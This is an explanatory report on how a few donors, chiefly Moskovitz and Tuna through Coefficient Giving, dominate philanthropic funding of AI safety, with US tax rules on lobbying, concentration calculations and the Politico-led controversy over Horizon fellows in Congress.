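# Concentrated philanthropic funding of AI safety as a target for political attack

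## The donors, the organisations and the dispute

Much of the non-profit work on the risks of artificial intelligence depends on money from a few wealthy donors. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Since 2023 journalists, investors and, most recently, the Trump administration have cited this reliance on a few donors to argue that the donors buy concern about AI, coordinate it or stand to profit from it.

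Critics make several different charges. One is about funding concentration, the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funder or few largest funders. Another is about placement fellowships, in which an outside body pays someone to work in a congressional office, agency, think tank or newsroom. Some critics allege astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Others point to donors who own shares in AI companies while paying for work on how governments should regulate those companies.

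AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Technical researchers study alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it pursues others). People working on policy propose testing, reporting and liability rules and try to interest governments in them. AI companies and some governments employ safety researchers too, but charities and university groups do much of the work. Coefficient Giving (2025), which funds such work, gave a reason for this when it announced its new name. It argued that competing companies have an incentive to spend too little on safety, because the rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Coefficient Giving is justifying its own role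 here, but its argument does show what the donors think they are paying for.

### Effective altruism and its donors

Many of the field's large donors come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces the idea to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do with their money. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

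The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risk from AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could bring both great benefit and great harm. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepts that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause but rejects equating it with EA, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His organisation supports the movement without directing it, and EA has no leader or official spokesperson.

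Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 to co-found Asana, a software company. Tuna had been a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Their foundation is Good Ventures. Its main grantmaking arm, the Good Ventures Foundation, is a private foundation that dates from 2012 (Good Ventures, *Our structure and leadership*). The couple did not build up a staff there. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that they instead worked with GiveWell on a separate project and always meant to share its research and recommendations with other donors. That project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all their causes, including malaria and housing policy.

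Good Ventures supplies most of the money, while Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible recipients and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, stated that Good Ventures had no employees of its own. The donors also help oversee the staff's work. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of the boards of both the company whose staff recommend grants and its affiliated research non-profit. Hassenfeld of GiveWell sits on the company's board.

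Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Sam Bankman-Fried also come up repeatedly in the dispute. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has given to AI safety groups for well over a decade and has invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and invested early in Anthropic, was for a time the best-known donor in effective altruism. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with AI among its priorities and stopped operating that November, when the exchange collapsed. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

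### From the donor to the employee

Suppose a research group wants to hire a policy analyst. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff looks into the group and recommends a grant. The money may then come from the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving Advisors (a public charity), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, or a donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends gifts). The research group uses the grant to pay the analyst's salary.

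American tax law treats funders differently depending on what kind of organisation they are, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide from the research service of the US Congress. A private foundation is a charity that draws its money from one or a few donors, while a public charity has broader support. Both fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The law presumes that a charity is a private foundation, and the charity generally has to prove public support or activity to avoid the stricter rules for foundations. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has more political freedom, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from tax. The Federal Election Commission's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (FEC, 2025) lists the limits on personal political gifts.

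| | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure | None | Public |
| Public charity | Limited | None | Known to the tax authority, not to the public |
| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, but not as the primary activity | Absent from the tax return |
| Individual | No limit under these rules | $3,500 per candidate per election; no limit on gifts to super PACs | Public for larger gifts to campaigns |

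Super PACs are committees that can accept unlimited donations because they spend independently of candidates. A charity's staff and directors can give to them, or campaign for a candidate, as private citizens, provided the charity does not support this activity.

"Lobbying" has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. It means contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, about proposing, supporting or opposing legislation. It generally excludes testimony given at a committee's official request, and it also excludes approaches to an agency about something other than legislation and non-partisan research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), such research may advocate a position as long as it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view. A think tank can therefore publish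 a report in favour of stricter AI rules without lobbying in the legal sense.

Public charities may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what they do. There is no fixed percentage, though courts have accepted shares of spending between 5 and 20 per cent. A charity that wants certainty can opt for a numerical test, described in the Internal Revenue Service's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this test, a group that spends $10 million a year on its charitable purposes may spend $650,000 on lobbying, which is $225,000 plus 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million. The ceiling is $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of spending. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities have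 chosen this test.

Private foundations cannot choose it. A foundation that fails to correct a lobbying expenditure in time owes a further 100 per cent on top of the 20 per cent tax, which Congress introduced in 1969. According to the IRS, however, foundations may lobby freely on decisions that could affect their own existence, powers or tax status, an exception of some importance to those under political pressure.

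The rules are looser when a foundation gives money to a public charity. A grant for general support is free of the tax, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying, unless the two sides agreed to that use orally or in writing. A grant for a particular project must also not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. The regulation gives the example of a $200,000 project with $20,000 set aside for lobbying. A foundation can give up to $180,000 without tax, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. It also owes tax on $20,000 if it tells the charity to use that much of the grant to hire a particular person to lobby. A foundation may therefore have followed the law even if a critic is right that its money helped sustain a group that lobbies.

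The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists a private foundation's grants to a 501(c)(4) as taxable unless the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility", which in effect means supervising how the recipient uses the money. Even then, the foundation may not pay for lobbying. Donors who want to pay for lobbying openly can give to a 501(c)(4) themselves and forgo the tax deduction. The Supreme Court relied on that alternative in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), when it upheld the limits on lobbying by charities. The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise lobbying through the tax system and had not stopped anyone from speaking.

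### Reporting, inference and penalty

In this dispute, a political attack means a public effort to discredit or penalise a field through its funders. The facts it uses may be true, and the attack itself may be fair.

A critic can simply report that Tuna chairs the boards of Coefficient Giving, or that a certain think tank has a grant from Good Ventures. Readers may want to know this when they weigh the think tank's advice. Such reporting is not an attack by itself, although others may use it in one.

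Two groups with the same donor have common funding. They coordinate if they agree on what to do or say, or take direction from the same person, and common funding does not by itself show that they do. A critic who infers bias from common funding needs a further premise about how the money affects people's judgement. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives someone a reason to judge differently from how their role requires, whether or not they do so, so finding one does not show that anyone's judgement has been affected.

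Critics can also judge a donor by the groups it has funded. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* covered Open Philanthropy's old grants on criminal justice and immigration. Curtis Schube, research director of the Center to Advance Security in America, concluded that the organisation "quietly funds all kinds of radical projects". A spokesperson for Coefficient Giving replied that the grants had aimed to improve public safety, cut government spending and keep families together, and that they had stopped in 2021. The two sides disagreed about what the grants revealed about the donor, though neither disputed that the grants existed.

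A critic can also seek a penalty, such as an investigation, the loss of tax exemption or forced disclosure of donors. The law on disclosure is not entirely settled. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Chung thinks a similar demand by Congress would probably survive, because Congress could make disclosure a condition of a tax benefit that organisations are free to decline.

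Charities can lose donations without a new law or a verdict against them. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, reported that sponsors of donor-advised funds had barred gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. A former general counsel of one large sponsor said that sponsors cut charities off to protect their own brands. The case did not involve AI, but some grants that Coefficient Giving recommends pass through donor-advised funds.

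### The dispute in outline

- 1952–54: Two select committees of the House of Representatives, the Cox Committee (1952–53) and the Reece Committee (1953–54), investigate tax-exempt foundations, in the older episode that most resembles the present one.
- 2023: Press reports, Politico's above all, describe how Open Philanthropy's money helps to pay for AI policy staff in Washington.
- 2025: David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, accuses a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and advocacy groups of manufacturing fear of AI.
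- September 2026: Senior figures in the Trump administration turn on effective altruism by name, in the week that Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes.

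## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving directed roughly 72 per cent of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 and will probably direct a little over half in 2026. Both figures are calculated from rough estimates and exclude spending by AI companies and governments. Including that spending could make the share far lower, so the charge of concentration depends a good deal on which total a critic uses.

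### Measures and totals

The simplest measures of concentration are the largest funder's share and the combined share of the three largest. Neither figure reflects how the remaining money is split, so economists often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share, written as a fraction of the total, and n is the number of funders. H is 1 if there is only one funder and 0.1 if there are ten equal funders. Squaring the shares gives large funders much more weight than small ones. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index.

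One donor's share of AI safety funding depends on what the total includes. Philanthropy is the natural total for judging whether non-profits looking for grants rely on one donor, because they can only apply for money that somebody is giving away. Judging whether one couple pays for most of the world's work on AI safety requires a larger total that also covers government institutes, university posts and the safety staff at AI companies.

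### The figures by funder and year

The most detailed recent list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public, updated the list on 1 November and calls many of its numbers best guesses.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 ($m) | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 409 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 0 |
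| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | no figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 35 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 0 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 10 |
| Four smaller funders | 33 | 7 |
| Total | 1,852 | 566 |

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis pools gifts from donors in several countries. Jaan Tallinn began funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 and was its only funder until this year. Lightcone Commons is a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators. Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

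Many of the figures in the 2026 column are targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic says it will give "up to" $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants and is listed among the four smaller funders.

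In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving puts its funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, is the sum of the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient's share for that year would be 69 per cent with the lower figure, so the choice of figure makes little difference to the share.

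Some of these commitments run for several years, so payments in any one year may be much lower than the headline total. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the organisation to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity and farm animals, so part of the more than $1 billion for AI will probably be paid in later years.

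The growth is recent. In October 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on the dangers of future AI models at more than $330 million, after about eight years of grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### A worked example

In the 2026 column, Coefficient Giving's share is 1,000 divided by 1,852, or 54 per cent. The top three funders, Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, together account for 78 per cent. The index adds up the squares of the funders' shares. Coefficient contributes 0.54², or 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and all the others together 0.008. The total is 0.33, the same as for three equal funders.

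Published commitments from outside philanthropy add little to the total. Nvidia has promised computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of more than £27 million. If a fifth of Nvidia's promise and the whole of the British fund were included, Coefficient Giving would still account for just over half of the total.

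AI companies probably pay their own safety staff much more in total, and Manifund's list does not cover that spending. For illustration, if five companies and governments each spent $400 million on AI safety, the total would be $2 billion.

| Total used | Largest funder | Top three | Index (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | 72% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | 54% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Philanthropy plus a hypothetical $2 billion, 2026 | 26% | 47% | 0.13 |

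Coefficient Giving is still the largest single spender on the wider total, but the field is only as concentrated as one with seven or eight equal funders. Coefficient Giving loses its majority once outside spending passes about $150 million a year, and its share drops below a tenth only if that spending exceeds about $8 billion.

The fall in Coefficient's share of philanthropy between 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. If the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview reaches only half its target, Coefficient's 2026 share goes back up to 67 per cent.

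Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's own $168 million for 2024 would be 22 to 37 per cent of that, although estimates from early 2025 put Good Ventures' share at more than half. The $168 million may leave out some policy grants, and the larger total may include work that others would not count. The same post nonetheless described Coefficient and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money.

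Critics are right that AI safety funding is concentrated for charities that need grants. A critic who says that Moskovitz and Tuna pay for most of the world's AI safety work would need figures for company and government spending to support the claim.

### Could grantees survive without the donor?

Concentration describes how much of the whole field's funding comes from a few donors. It is separate from dependence, which is whether a particular group could survive losing its main donor, and from control, which is whether that donor steers the group's work. A group that gets all its money from one donor might be able to replace that donor in a month if others were ready to fund it.

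Some of the larger grantees have diversified their funding. BlueDot Impact had raised $71 million by September 2026, of which $25.6 million, or 36 per cent, came from one three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI obtained its funding commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Many other groups, however, drew about four fifths of their budgets from Good Ventures in early 2025.

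Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source. A group that will take no more than half from Good Ventures needs a dollar from somebody else for each dollar it accepts. An outside donor's gift therefore goes further, but losing a dollar of outside money can cost the group two dollars. In May 2026 Coefficient's AI teams advertised for staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its author told a reader that good groups could still be short of money because some were trying to diversify and money from other donors was scarcer than Coefficient's.

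The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is the closest the field has come to a test of its dependence on major funders. Longview had received $17.9 million from the fund, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Longview survived, and in 2025 it directed more than $60 million to AI safety, over twice its figure for the previous year. But *Longtermist Funders*, an unsigned online overview, describes the collapse as the field's loss of a significant planned source of money that other funders have only partly replaced. Some recall people leaving their jobs to found safety groups because of the new money, then having to compete for funding that had shrunk back to its earlier level.

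Longview may not be typical, since it mostly advises other donors and can find new ones, while a laboratory with a payroll has less room to adjust. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, so few groups can have built their whole budgets around it, and the largest donor stayed in place throughout. The episode shows that the field can withstand the loss of a large new funder, but losing Coefficient Giving would be much worse. To make up the difference, the other funders in Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did in 2025, or 2.2 times as much as they are estimated to give in 2026.

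### Does the donor steer the work?

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds might be sentient, and organisations close to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning. These organisations included LessWrong, the community's main discussion site, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups.

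The staff who investigate grants did not always agree with the donors about such limits. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, such as funding some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. So Moskovitz and Tuna use their own judgment about what to fund. When one donor provides more than half the money, a refusal can decide whether a whole line of work goes ahead.

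It did not do so in every case. Macroscopic lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests, which covers some of what Good Ventures stopped funding. LessWrong is still running, and its head, Oliver Habryka, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Moskovitz promised about $5 million for the platform's first round, and its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. Two years after the withdrawals, people from two of the excluded organisations were helping to judge applications for some of Moskovitz's money.

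Coefficient Giving also considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks are missing. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research group under Geoffrey Irving. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, its staff find a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the project start quickly, and they often do some "creative steering and reshaping" of outside proposals. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* names some of the gaps, including policy work in neglected countries and better security software for AI developers.

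The funder openly steers the research agenda. To show that it also tells researchers what to conclude, a critic would need evidence such as a suppressed report or a grant that ended after an unwelcome finding.

Another funder has come closer to controlling speech. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The organisation that runs its grant rounds has also said that it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Such a rule gives grantees a reason to watch what they say, even if many people would approve of it.

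### Why so few donors paid

The usual defence of this concentration is that hardly anybody else was willing to fund the work. When Open Philanthropy entered the field, the case for the danger was largely theoretical, and Berger has said that he was sceptical of this focus when he joined. Large foundations mostly stayed away. *Longtermist Funders* reports that the Gates Foundation spends about $7 billion a year but only a minimal amount on AI safety, and that the Wellcome Trust's spending on AI safety is also minimal.

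Some donors that could have made AI safety funding less concentrated have not provided lasting support. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money did not seem to have materialised and that the announcement was no longer on the fund's website. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down.

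Berger also argues that philanthropy suits the task. In the Semafor interview that TNW reported, he said that governments move too slowly and that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", referring to the companies. He sees philanthropic money as a way to pay for public goods until regulators are ready.

Coefficient Giving's early entry then made the concentration harder to undo. It has more experience with AI safety grants than anyone else, so new donors ask it for advice. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. It has also had trouble hiring enough people to assess proposals, which suggests that even a well-funded rival would take time to develop.

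This defence counters the suspicion that Moskovitz and Tuna set out to dominate the field, since they seem to have funded it because it had little money. It is less relevant to the effects of their dominance, because a funder who became dominant by accident has the same power to close off a line of work as one who planned it.

### Attempts to widen the base

Coefficient Giving wants more donors, and it changed its name partly to signal this. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount. The objection is that these donors rely on the same staff, so if they follow Coefficient's recommendations, the field gains funders without gaining independent judgements about what to fund.

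Other new funders are more independent. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Astralis says that no single donor dominates its pool and that it takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends a fellowship programme in Washington to entrepreneurs who have promised to give money away. These sources are much smaller than Coefficient Giving, though Astralis plans to reach about $100 million this year.

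#### Money from AI companies and their staff

The largest prospective source of funding is the wealth of people who build AI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company matches its employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake that The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued before the listing at $75–100 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together could give about $37 billion a year.

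Most of this will not go to AI safety, and none of it is certain. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the money could also go to other causes, including global health and animal welfare. But the sums are so large that even a small share would matter. If the co-founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

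Adding this hypothetical sum to the 2026 figures as a single funder lowers the Herfindahl index from 0.33 to 0.27, meaning that funding would be less concentrated by that measure. But the new largest donor would be the founders of a company whose products the field is supposed to examine, and few of today's critics would see that as an improvement. Some people within the field also worry that such donors would favour technical research over campaigns to slow AI down. More broadly, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that many in AI safety might become too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

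The funding is also at financial risk because, as TNW pointed out, a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One gave a figure of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the existing funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI. Another colleague replied that safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. That seems right if disappointing technology causes the crash, but a crash caused by a serious accident would reduce funding when outside scrutiny was needed more.

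#### Government money

Government funding could in principle end the field's dependence on private fortunes. Britain's Alignment Project is one attempt, but its pooled fund is only partly public because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, two government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI systems reliable and understandable.

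Sums of that size cannot replace Coefficient Giving's funding. Public grants of this kind go to technical research, so they would do little for a think tank that wants to criticise the government's AI policy. After an election, a ministry can also lose interest as quickly as a donor can.

### More donors from the same circle

Some of the funds share the same backers. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and is paying $29 million to Tallinn's $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's AI money for 2026 comes from Good Ventures, adding Moskovitz's contributions to these two funds raises the couple's share of the philanthropic total from 54 to 56 per cent. Funding is therefore slightly more concentrated than the list of funders suggests.

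Coefficient Giving is also helping its grantees grow now so that they will be ready for new donors' money. This is sensible planning, but those donors may find that Coefficient has already chosen the field's leading organisations and helped to found some of them.

More donors would make research groups less dependent on any one of them, even if the donors all shared the same worries. A group with five supporters can risk offending one. The existing donors also have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Macroscopic is interested in misuse and in cooperation between AI systems. It would be odd to demand that donors not believe in the cause they fund, since people who pay for work on climate change, for example, generally think climate change is a problem.

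Some critics object to the funders' shared outlook, and on policy Coefficient Giving itself concedes that they have a point. It wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from European ones, because the source of a group's money affects its influence. On that reasoning, one sizeable conservative foundation would do more for the field's standing in Washington than a dozen more technology investors from San Francisco. More money for the same camp would also be unlikely to reduce polarisation. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it.

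Donors from well outside the circle have so far given very little. The Packard Foundation, a long-established American foundation, made grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to a series of meetings between leading scientists from around the world (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

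## Paying for people in Congress and in newsrooms

Many of the accusations that donors have bought influence over AI policy go back to one Politico story, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to launch in 2022.

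### The Politico report and the replies

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, which worried several of Bordelon's sources. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others were at think tanks, including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

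Some critics objected to the ideas that came with the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from the harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Two specialists in congressional ethics objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI firms. He wanted full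 disclosure.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said his organisation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate legal entity. He said it was "misguided" to think that financial gain motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees.

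### How a placement works

Zwetsloot described how the fellowship works in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington makes policy and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon funds the fellow for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year plus help with health insurance, while recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

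Once fellows arrive, the host assigns their work. Heinrich's office told Bordelon that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Open Philanthropy had said on its web page that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress about technology, so nobody disputed that they might work close to policy decisions.

Bordelon cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets non-profits cover these salaries. The government sometimes repays the employer. When the Biden administration borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET, the university kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

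Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, directly or indirectly, beyond widening the fellow's knowledge. The Senate requires people who work full time in an office for more than 90 days a year while paid from outside the Senate to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Neither rule clearly settles the case Bordelon described, in which the official sponsor takes no policy positions but one of its donors does.

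### Five premises

Bordelon's story suggests an argument that he did not set out in full. It needs five premises:

1. The donor pays for the fellows.
2. The donor influences who becomes a fellow.
3. The fellows already hold the donor's views, or adopt them.
4. The host offices make different decisions because of the fellows.
5. Those decisions favour companies with ties to the donor.

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Levine would not say how much it had added since, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times the $2.66 million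 Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent non-profit, so at that stage it could have run without its other supporters, who included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

There is also some evidence that the donor influenced selection. Bordelon found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The document also said that ideological diversity was valued and that no particular worldview was expected. By October 2023, the wording about shared interests was missing from Horizon's web page. Open Philanthropy therefore signalled to the first applicants what sort of person it hoped for, which weakens Levine's account of a hands-off donor. Bordelon had no comparable evidence about later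 cohorts.

He mostly left readers to infer the fellows' own views. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had studied how to audit AI tools for equity and looked at technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls. The newspaper also noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. Self-selection probably still has some effect, because an engineer who worries about AI has more reason than most to apply to a programme with this history. A survey of fellows before and after their placements would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

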